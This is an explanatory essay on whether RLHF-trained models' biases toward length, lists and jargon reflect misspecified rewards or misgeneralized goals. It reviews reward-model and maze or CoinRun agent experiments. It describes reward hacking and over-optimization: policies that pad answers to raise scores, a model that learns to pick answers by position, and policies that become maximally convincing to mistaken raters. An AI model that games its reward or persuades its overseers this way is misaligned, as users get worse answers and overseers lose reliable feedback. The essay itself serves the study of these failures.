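# Length, formatting and hedging biases in preference-trained language models: misgeneralized goals or misspecified rewards?

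## Preference training and two ways it can go wrong

Preference training, or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), teaches a chatbot's language model from comparisons between answers. A rater picks one of two answers to the same question, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Models trained this way often write more than a question needs, break their answers into lists and bold text, and express caution or confidence in set ways. These faults are minor but easy to measure. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, treat them as a litmus test because developers who cannot direct such trivial behaviour have little reason to expect to direct consequential behaviour.

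Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *RM-Bench*, a test set for reward models, the networks that score answers during preference training. They used one such network to score three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, a single sentence explaining that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A wrong answer, identical except that "entanglement" replaced "superposition", scored 4.47. The third answer kept the mistake and added an empty clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scored 4.66, higher than the correct answer.

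Lists can have a similar effect. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers, such as a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise (heart, bones, mood), as numbered lists with the same content, and the models they tested usually favoured the list. Reward models differ on length, though. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes so much lower that a short wrong answer beat a long correct one.

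The error in the cat example may have arisen because raters like padding, or because they wanted correct answers and the network learned the wrong pattern from their choices. If a chatbot trained on these scores then starts to pad everything, it might be doing what its reward favours, or it might have picked up a habit that the reward doesn't favour. Telling these possibilities apart requires some detail about how the training works.

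### From text prediction to a trained policy

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the network to imitate good answers to example prompts. The resulting model can already answer questions, and it serves as the starting point, or reference model, for later training.

The next step is to collect preference labels, each of which records a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Some of this data only loosely reflects human preference. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets. One contains the choices of human annotators, and another infers preferences from upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. The third dataset's creators prompted a model for good answers and for deliberately unhelpful ones, then labelled the pairs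 accordingly, without anyone choosing between the answers.

A reward model then learns to predict the labels. It is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, the reward, for an answer to a prompt. The standard way to connect those numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here y₁ and y₂ are two answers to the same prompt, r(y) is the score the reward model gives to answer y, and P is the predicted probability that a rater picks y₁. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for y₁ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. If the cat scores are read on this scale, the correct answer has about a 45% chance of being picked over the padded wrong one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize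 the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the labelled pairs.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so a score of 4.66 means nothing on its own. The formula also has no term for the rater's reasons. Any feature that helps predict the winner reduces the training loss, so word count can reduce it just as truthfulness can, if longer answers win more often than not. A feature that always or usually accompanies the rewarded outcome in training is a confounded cue, because the training signal does not separate it from what the designers care about.

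The final step is policy optimization. The language model now takes the name "policy", the general term for a system trained to act, and its actions are the answers it writes. An algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimization), has it write many answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts it to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the first term, x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score (written r(y) in the earlier formula), and E means the average over prompts and answers. In the second, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two are. To compute it, one samples answers from the policy, divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero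 when the models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Without this KL penalty, a policy trained to maximize reward tends to end up writing strange text that scores well. Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04 in their standard runs and 0.12 in their strict ones; training did not converge at larger values.

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form. Its probability of writing an answer is proportional to

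π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

That is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If the reference model were equally likely to write any of the three cat answers, the ideal policy would write the padded wrong answer about six times as often as the correct one with β at 0.1, and about ninety times as often with β at 0.04. A gap of 0.18 in score can therefore produce a large difference in behaviour. These figures aren't predictions, because real training runs stop short of the ideal and reward scales differ from model to model.

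Singhal and colleagues print some of a model's answers from before and after PPO. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model at first gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote a paragraph that covered comfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that the reason was mostly choice and comfort. But on a multiple-choice question about what a magnet can separate, the short answer from before PPO was "paper cups and plastic cups", while the long one from after it correctly picked the iron and aluminium nails before rambling through the other options. Longer answers can be better, which is partly why the habit is hard to judge.

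Some developers use DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model. The ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's still defines an implicit reward, but researchers have no separate scoring network to examine.

### Misspecified rewards and misgeneralized goals

Reward misspecification means that the training reward favours behaviour the designers did not want. The policy may learn perfectly well, but from a bad target. Goal misgeneralization means that a policy trained with correct feedback competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace misspecification to the difficulty of writing down what people want, and misgeneralization to training on limited data. They add that both can happen in the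 same system.

The standard example of a misgeneralized goal is a simulated mouse that was rewarded for reaching cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the same corner. When researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still ran skilfully to that corner.

A footnote in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the source of the mouse example, distinguishes the two failures by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores highly under misspecification, because the reward favours it, and poorly under misgeneralization, because the policy is pursuing a different goal. The mouse in the empty corner gets no cheese and no reward, so its behaviour is clearly misgeneralization.

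The test works well for mazes because the reward there is a line of code, and whether the mouse reaches the cheese is unambiguous. In preference training the reward is itself a learned model, and "the reward" could mean at least three things: what users want, what the raters chose, or the number the reward model outputs. The test's result depends on which one is meant. A policy that writes the padded cat answer gets a high score from the reward model, so by the footnote's test the reward is misspecified. A careful rater who knows some physics would rate the same answer poorly. If such raters supplied the labels, the fault lies in the reward model, which learned from acceptable labels and then scored a new answer by the wrong feature.

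That last failure can be called reward-model misgeneralization. As with the mouse, a network learned the wrong lesson from good data, but this network produces the reward instead of acting on it, so the policy is trained on a bad target. People who call length bias "misgeneralization" and people who call it "misspecification" can therefore be describing the same event, the first referring to what the reward model learned and the second to the reward the policy receives. Some of the disagreement is substantive, though. Fein and colleagues, for instance, object that much earlier work focuses the blame on simple correlations that reward models pick up, and so downplays failures caused by misspecification.

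### Four places where a surface proxy can enter

A surface proxy is an easily detected feature, such as length or list formatting, that correlates with quality in the training data but is not quality itself. The raters, the reward model, the optimizer and the policy's own generalization can each introduce a bias toward it. Experimenters can partly separate these sources by changing one stage at a time. Singhal and colleagues did this for length by rebalancing the labels in some runs, changing how the reward model was trained in others, and raising β or dropping long answers during optimization in the rest.

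These biases may start with the raters, in which case every later stage of training may be working as intended. A rater in a hurry may assume that the longer of two answers is more thorough, or trust the one with tidy headings. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted words in a large set of choices by users of a public chatbot-comparison site. The chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. This gap doesn't show that anyone chose an answer for its length, since the longer answers may also have contained more. Zhang and colleagues also worry that a small group of paid labellers stands in for everyone who will later use the model. Raters can also be wrong about the facts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes policies that learn to be maximally convincing because their supervisors assign rewards based on false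 beliefs, and classes this as reward misspecification.

The reward model can also introduce a proxy, or strengthen a weak one, when the raters' choices were reasonable. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a widely used public preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench. It scored the better answer higher 87.6% of the time when that answer was also longer or more heavily formatted. When the worse answer had the advantage in style, accuracy fell to 42.4%, which is below chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the defect jointly to the data, in which style does predict the preferred answer, and to a training process that arrived at a solution relying on style. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on pairs rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time. Averaged over length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the presence of the feature had a correlation of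 +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. This is fairly good evidence that something goes wrong after the rating stage, although the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the ones who had labelled the training data.

The optimizer is a different sort of entry point, because it mostly amplifies a proxy that is already there. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a compact way to see how. It splits the reward into two parts,

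r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable the answer truly is, s is a spurious component such as a bonus for length, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the true part. Put this into the formula for the ideal policy and both parts end up inside the same exponential. The optimizer has no access to the split, so it raises the total by whatever route is easiest, and Zhang and colleagues point out that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content. An appendix to the 2026 paper works through a case in which optimization lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, separates this from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones of the same task. An over-optimized policy really does get better at earning reward,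 and the trouble is that reward and usefulness have parted ways.

The last of the four possibilities, an error in the policy's own generalization, is the only one that matches the mouse. The reward scores every answer the policy gives in training correctly, but the policy still learns the wrong rule because following a confounded cue would have earned the same reward. The error becomes visible only under distribution shift, when the inputs differ from those in training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) creates this situation by training a language model on multiple-choice questions arranged so that the correct option was A. The answer key was accurate for that training set, but the policy learned to choose by position rather than by correctness. The equivalent for length would be a policy that keeps padding its answers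 even where the reward model itself scores the short answer higher. That policy would have learned a rule that departs from its reward, but this would be goal misgeneralization in the strict sense only if its training scores had also been correct.

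## What the maze and CoinRun agents learned

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with program-generated levels, and trained agents from scratch with PPO. The agents saw only the screen pixels. They typically trained on 100,000 different levels, far too many for a memorized route to work, and became good at the games.

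### Moving the coin and the cheese

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

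An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the number it collects means little without a comparison. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 random-coin levels. A simple script that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the small difference plausibly reflects the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they show, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

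Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which varying shares had a randomly placed coin. A share of just 2% made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares helped further. The network could evidently learn the intended goal, but the original training levels did not require it to.

The mouse experiment had the same design, with the upper right corner of the maze in place of the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a corner region, and enlarged that region from one training run to the next. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though by then the cheese was usually not in the exact corner. Agents can therefore learn to follow a confounded cue even when it is imperfect. This matters for length because longer answers are often, but not always, preferred.

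In the game Keys and Chests, the proxy, collecting keys, helps the agent earn reward. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes even tried to collect the keys shown in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Length may be a similar proxy, because an answer needs some words to be informative.

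In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. At test time it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way). This is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was equally compatible with both.

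In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found that their apparent preference for colour over shape depended on which colours were tested. The original game shrank its images before passing them to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. Agents still preferred the gem after the researchers removed this difference, but many chose the line when it was green instead of red. The agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. The researchers argue that each agent had learned to find the yellow line mainly through one channel, more or less arbitrarily. Agents that differed only in the random seed used for training could end up with different preferences.

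Other maze agents have shown the opposite bias. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents to find objects of a given colour and shape. Shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour did, so the cue that looks obvious to people may not be the one a network uses.

### Why a proxy can be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorize action sequences that fail when anything changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so they are little help in predicting when the failure will occur. That depends mostly on inductive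 bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to learn some patterns more readily than others.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives two reasons to expect proxies to have an advantage. A proxy may use simpler features than the intended goal, since going right doesn't require recognizing a coin. It may also be denser, meaning the agent encounters it more often than the real reward, as with keys in an environment that rewards opening chests. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. The simplicity argument applies most naturally to a network trained from scratch, though, and a language model already has much richer features when preference training starts.

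The experiments also revealed a discrepancy between the two components that PPO trains, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were high near the end of a level, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to move right. Neither matched the reward, which was still correct. Preference training with PPO also uses an actor and a critic.

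Earlier training can also affect what an agent values. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents in two stages, each with a different target object. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first target, even when those features no longer earned reward. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second target. The agents' choices were also fairly coherent. Brown and Young scored each object and predicted choices from the score differences, with the same logistic formula that reward models use. They correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of held-out pairs, although nothing in training had directly rewarded those preferences. Language models also go through several stages of training, but Brown and Young describe their mazes as a toy setting, and the result may not carry over.

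### Formal definitions

Low reward in a new environment could just mean that the agent has stopped working. To rule this out, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its behaviour. On one, it is an "agent" in a technical sense, a system that acts to increase some reward function R. On the other it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule d for turning observations into actions. For a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run, they define an agent mixture and a device mixture:

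p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first sum averages over possible reward functions and gives the probability of τ if the system were pursuing one of them. The second averages over possible rules. The η terms are prior weights for how plausible each reward function or rule is before anyone looks at the behaviour. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its runs in the new environment.

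Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities for hand-built trajectories on a 20-by-20 grid. When the goal had moved and the trajectory still led efficiently to its old position, the agent explanation was about eight million times as likely as the device explanation. The device explanation was more likely for a trajectory that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route, so the definition separated the two failures on this grid. They concede that sensible priors over goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence that the CoinRun agents were pursuing a goal comes from observing their behavior. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the definition only semi-formal because it never specifies what counts as low reward.

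Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a looser definition that applies to any learning system, and include language models among their examples. They look for three things:

- misgeneralization: the model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, without further training there;
- robust capabilities: it visibly keeps its skills;
- an attributable goal: there is some non-trivial task on which its behaviour in the new setting is close to optimal.

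One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following even as its score fell. This behaviour meets all three requirements for goal misgeneralization. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, so it misgeneralized without pursuing a goal.

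Shah and colleagues add that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count a model as capable of a task if a prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning quickly gets it to do the task well. They do not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Goal misgeneralization is possible because two goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls "goal-environment ambiguity".

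### Inside a maze network

With these definitions, researchers infer a goal from behaviour alone. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. The network came from the experiment with the growing region and had been trained with cheese placed anywhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. They tested it on about 5,200 mazes where the cheese lay outside that area and the path forked, one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner.

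The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Its choice depended on the layout. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the corner or the fork. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. They suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, since straight-line distance from the fork improved the predictions even after they accounted for the number of steps. The evidence for this trigger is weak, because leaving out straight-line distance reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

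About halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with values recorded in another maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer often drew the agent towards a chosen spot. The channels might encode only where the cheese is, not a drive to reach it, but either way the network had not simply failed to detect the cheese.

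The description "its goal is the corner" is therefore too simple for this network, though it may still be right for the mouse in the standard example. Mini and colleagues report that the networks trained with cheese only in the exact corner, or in a 2-by-2 area, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region. A language model could likewise pad some kinds of answers and not others, and a single average length would not show this.

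### Choosing levels that separate goal from proxy

The 2% result from CoinRun suggests a general remedy: train on more situations where the proxy and the goal diverge. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call these distinguishing levels and work out how many an agent needs. Suppose returns (total rewards) run from 0 to 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner can be perfect on the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the optimum may well produce this mouse. Their first theorem shows more generally that when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the proxy counts as good enough. The theorem doesn't show that training will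 find that policy.

Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the policy's return. An adversary selects the levels where regret is highest, and the policy trains to reduce it. If the mouse sought the corner, the adversary would keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so averaging over levels would no longer hide the mouse's failures. By the second theorem, a policy within a small error of the optimum for this objective is also within that error of the best possible return on the true goal, whatever mix of the available levels it later faces.

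The method helps in practice, but it depends on a good adversary. With random sampling, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in the corner maze and in a version of Keys and Chests, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish. All the regret-based methods worked with 1% in the corner maze. The strongest combination worked with every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it required the exact value of the best possible return. When the same adversary had to estimate that return in Keys and Chests, it did worse than random sampling. If the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if it could create some.

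Armstrong and colleagues tried another approach in CoinRun, using a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. The algorithm compared unlabelled test levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, roughly "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A person picked one, and after further training on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. This is a company's test of its own product in one game, but it shows that the agent was missing little information.

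In preference training, a distinguishing level corresponds to a prompt on which a short answer is better than a long one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases. If raters or reward models score long answers higher on these prompts too, adding more of them will only reinforce the habit of writing long answers.

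### A checklist for language models

A habit such as padding is the same phenomenon as the mouse in the corner if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The reward correctly scored the answers that the policy wrote during training. Anyone making the claim has to say whether "the reward" means users' wishes, raters' choices or the reward model's output, and keep to that meaning throughout.
2. A particular feature, such as length, usually went along with high reward in training, and the new prompts separate the two.
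3. On the new prompts, the policy's answers score poorly on that same reward. A high score would point to misspecification instead.
4. The policy still writes competent answers and could write the better one, for example after a brief instruction or a little fine-tuning.
5. The policy produces the feature more often than chance or an unrelated habit would explain, and adapts its means to the prompt. A model that adds examples to one answer and background to another is a better candidate than one that ends every answer with the same stock paragraph, which is closer to a device.

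## How reward models come to favour length

The first condition on that checklist is that the reward scored the training answers correctly. For length, this condition could fail because the labels favour long answers, or because a reward model learns to favour them from labels that barely do.

### How well length predicts the labels

Singhal and colleagues tested, on three preference datasets, a rule that always picks the longer answer. The rule agrees with the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT (labelled by human annotators), 59.6% on Stack (labelled by upvotes) and 63.1% on RLCD (where a model wrote the answers to be good or bad). Guessing would agree 50% of the time.

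The Bradley–Terry formula turns these percentages into scores. Suppose a reward model could see only which of two answers was longer. The best it could do is give the longer one a fixed bonus d, chosen so that the predicted probability matches the observed frequency. On WebGPT this means

σ(d) = 0.557, so d = ln(0.557/0.443) ≈ 0.23

The bonus would be 0.39 on Stack and 0.54 on RLCD. The WebGPT bonus barely lowers the average training loss, from 0.693 to 0.687. From these labels alone, one might expect length to play a minor part in the finished reward model.

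Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets, starting from a seven-billion-parameter language model. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each set. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. A correlation of 0.72 means that length statistically accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

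The 0.23 and the 0.72 are less contradictory than they look, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the length bonus. A reward model that added a tiny amount per word and ignored everything else would have a correlation of 1. The 0.72 therefore shows that little besides length separated the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, not that the model gave too large a bonus for each word. Its accuracy also suggests this. On held-out WebGPT pairs it picked the labelled winner 61.5% of the time, only six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer. The other two reward models had learned more, with accuracies of 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD.

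Reward modelling doesn't necessarily favour longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on labels for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3. They find this unsurprising because short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless. The labels evidently affect the direction of the bias, even if they don't explain its strength.

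### Easy pairs and hard pairs

To find out where the correlation came from, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs over five passes through the training data. After each pass except the first, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score. The average of these differences is the model's confidence on that pair. It is large and positive when the model scores the chosen answer much higher, large and negative when it scores the rejected answer much higher, and near zero when the scores are close. They then grouped pairs with similar confidence and calculated how often the longer answer was the chosen one in each group.

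The model's confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. On the rest, it followed length closely. When the model was confidently right, the chosen answer was usually the longer one. Its confident errors usually came from scoring the longer answer higher when the shorter one had been chosen, even though it had already trained on those labels several times. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to learn anything from most preference pairs and so rely too heavily on a few easy ones, where length predicts the preferred response. If so, a slight imbalance in the labels towards longer responses can have a large effect because the models learn little else from the data.

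The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. A reward model that relied on length for any reason would be most confident on pairs whose lengths differed a lot, and would be right or wrong on them depending on whether the rater had picked the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues tried a more direct test by retraining on about half of the pairs, which they describe as the low-confidence ones. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. If a few easy pairs were the main cause, removing them should have lowered the correlation more, especially on WebGPT.

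Another of their experiments supports the broader idea that length fills a gap. They added 25% more training pairs, each combining an answer to the prompt that had lost its original comparison with an answer to an unrelated prompt that had won its own, and labelled the relevant answer as the winner. These pairs teach relevance and were not designed to target length, but the correlation still dropped to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Much of the original correlation was therefore not helping the reward models predict the labels.

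### Balancing the labels

The obvious remedy is to remove the imbalance. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length, in steps of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and discarded pairs until the longer and the shorter answer won equally often in every group. Knowing which answer is longer then no longer helps predict which one was preferred.

| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, balanced labels | Correlation with length, original | Correlation with length, balanced |
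|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation and left a reward model that was barely better than chance. This suggests that the original model had learned little except length, though probably slightly more than the low accuracy implies. Balancing discards at least 11% of the WebGPT pairs (the gap between 55.7% and 44.3%), so the new model had less to learn from. The test pairs also presumably still favoured longer answers, in which case ignoring length would have lowered the model's accuracy. The Stack result is more encouraging, because a reward model with almost no correlation with length still predicted 61.9% of the labels.

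Balancing the data may remove some preferences worth keeping. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which balancing lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. These prompts presumably include requests for detailed explanations.

The RLCD result is the exception, since the correlation hardly moved. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the bias may be harder to eliminate there, but it may also not all be bias. Answers in RLCD average only 45 tokens, and at that length a few more words may well add something useful. A perfect reward model would then also give longer answers higher scores, however carefully balanced its training data. The correlation alone doesn't show whether a reward model favours length itself or the useful content that longer answers add.

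### Separating length from content

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, treat this as a problem of cause and effect. What matters is how the score would change if an answer gained one attribute and stayed the same in every other respect:

ATE = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

ATE stands for average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of experiments. Here y(1) is an answer with the attribute, y(0) is the same answer without it, and E is again the average over prompts and answers. Real datasets don't contain such pairs, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite existing answers.

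Rewriting creates its own problem, because the language model also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measuring how much the opening letter affected a reward model's scores. The letter should have no effect. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone who simply compared the two scores would attribute the two-point difference to the opening letter.

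Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o revised the first rewrite so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the correct difference of zero. They prove that the method works on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the reward independently of the attribute under study.

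They then applied the method to several leading reward models. The estimated effect of length was much smaller than in a plain comparison of long and short answers, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This seriously challenges evidence based on correlations, including the 0.72 from Singhal and colleagues, although they at least compared answers to the same prompt. It explains less well the firm errors in their training data, where the reward model preferred the longer answer and the rater the shorter one.

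### Five features on rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double-rewriting method to compare reward models with people. They studied five features:

- length, meaning extra words that add little;
- structure, mainly list formatting;
- jargon, meaning technical terms that the reader doesn't need;
- flattery, or excessive agreement with the user;
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

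GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed a pair, and there were 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Each flattery question expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

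Four reward models scored the pairs, all trained on Skywork, a public collection that combines several preference datasets. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote. Paid online workers judged the pairs for four of the features. Judging vagueness required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature wins. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. The benchmark for a reward model's skew is the human skew, which need not be 50%. If people choose the version with a list nine times out of ten, a good reward model should do so about as often.

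The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features, but it was lowest for structure, at about 15%, and above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. The average correlations reported earlier, −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with reward model choices, also obscure differences between features, because they combine a feature that people like with others that they dislike.

### What raters like and what reward models overweight

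Lists belong to the first group. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about equally often. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs where only one answer was structured, the labels also favoured that answer, 65.5% of the time. If chatbots use too many lists, a reward model trained on these labels is mostly reproducing raters' preferences.

The reward models have learned how often people choose lists, but the low miscalibration for structure is weak evidence that they have learned when a list helps. Two judges who each picked the list 89.5% of the time, regardless of whether it was useful, would disagree on about 19% of pairs, only a little more than the observed 15%.

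Jargon is different. In the Skywork sample, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none, so the labels mildly favoured it. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the feature, people chose the jargon in only 20.9% of pairs. A likely reason is that technical language in the training data often came with expert content, and raters were choosing the content. The reward models scored the jargon higher 47.5% of the time, which is close to no preference and doesn't reflect how much people disliked jargon when it added nothing.

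This looks like reward-model misgeneralization. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* separates "reward misgeneralization" from ambiguous preferences and from misspecified models of preference. For jargon, people's preference was at least not very ambiguous, but the reward models' choices were almost unrelated to it. With these two skews, choosing independently of people would produce disagreement on 49% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with people slightly more often than that.

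For length, the gap between reward models and people was about as wide. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the correlation between length and human choices was similar in the Skywork sample and the rewritten pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter version. A simple imbalance in the Skywork labels therefore does not easily explain the reward models' preference, unlike in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used.

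The evidence on length has weaknesses, though, because it is almost impossible to lengthen an answer without changing anything else. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample pair, the short version lists three benefits of exercise. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a daily target of thirty minutes and a reference to cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more jargon. A reward model might prefer it for reasons other than length.

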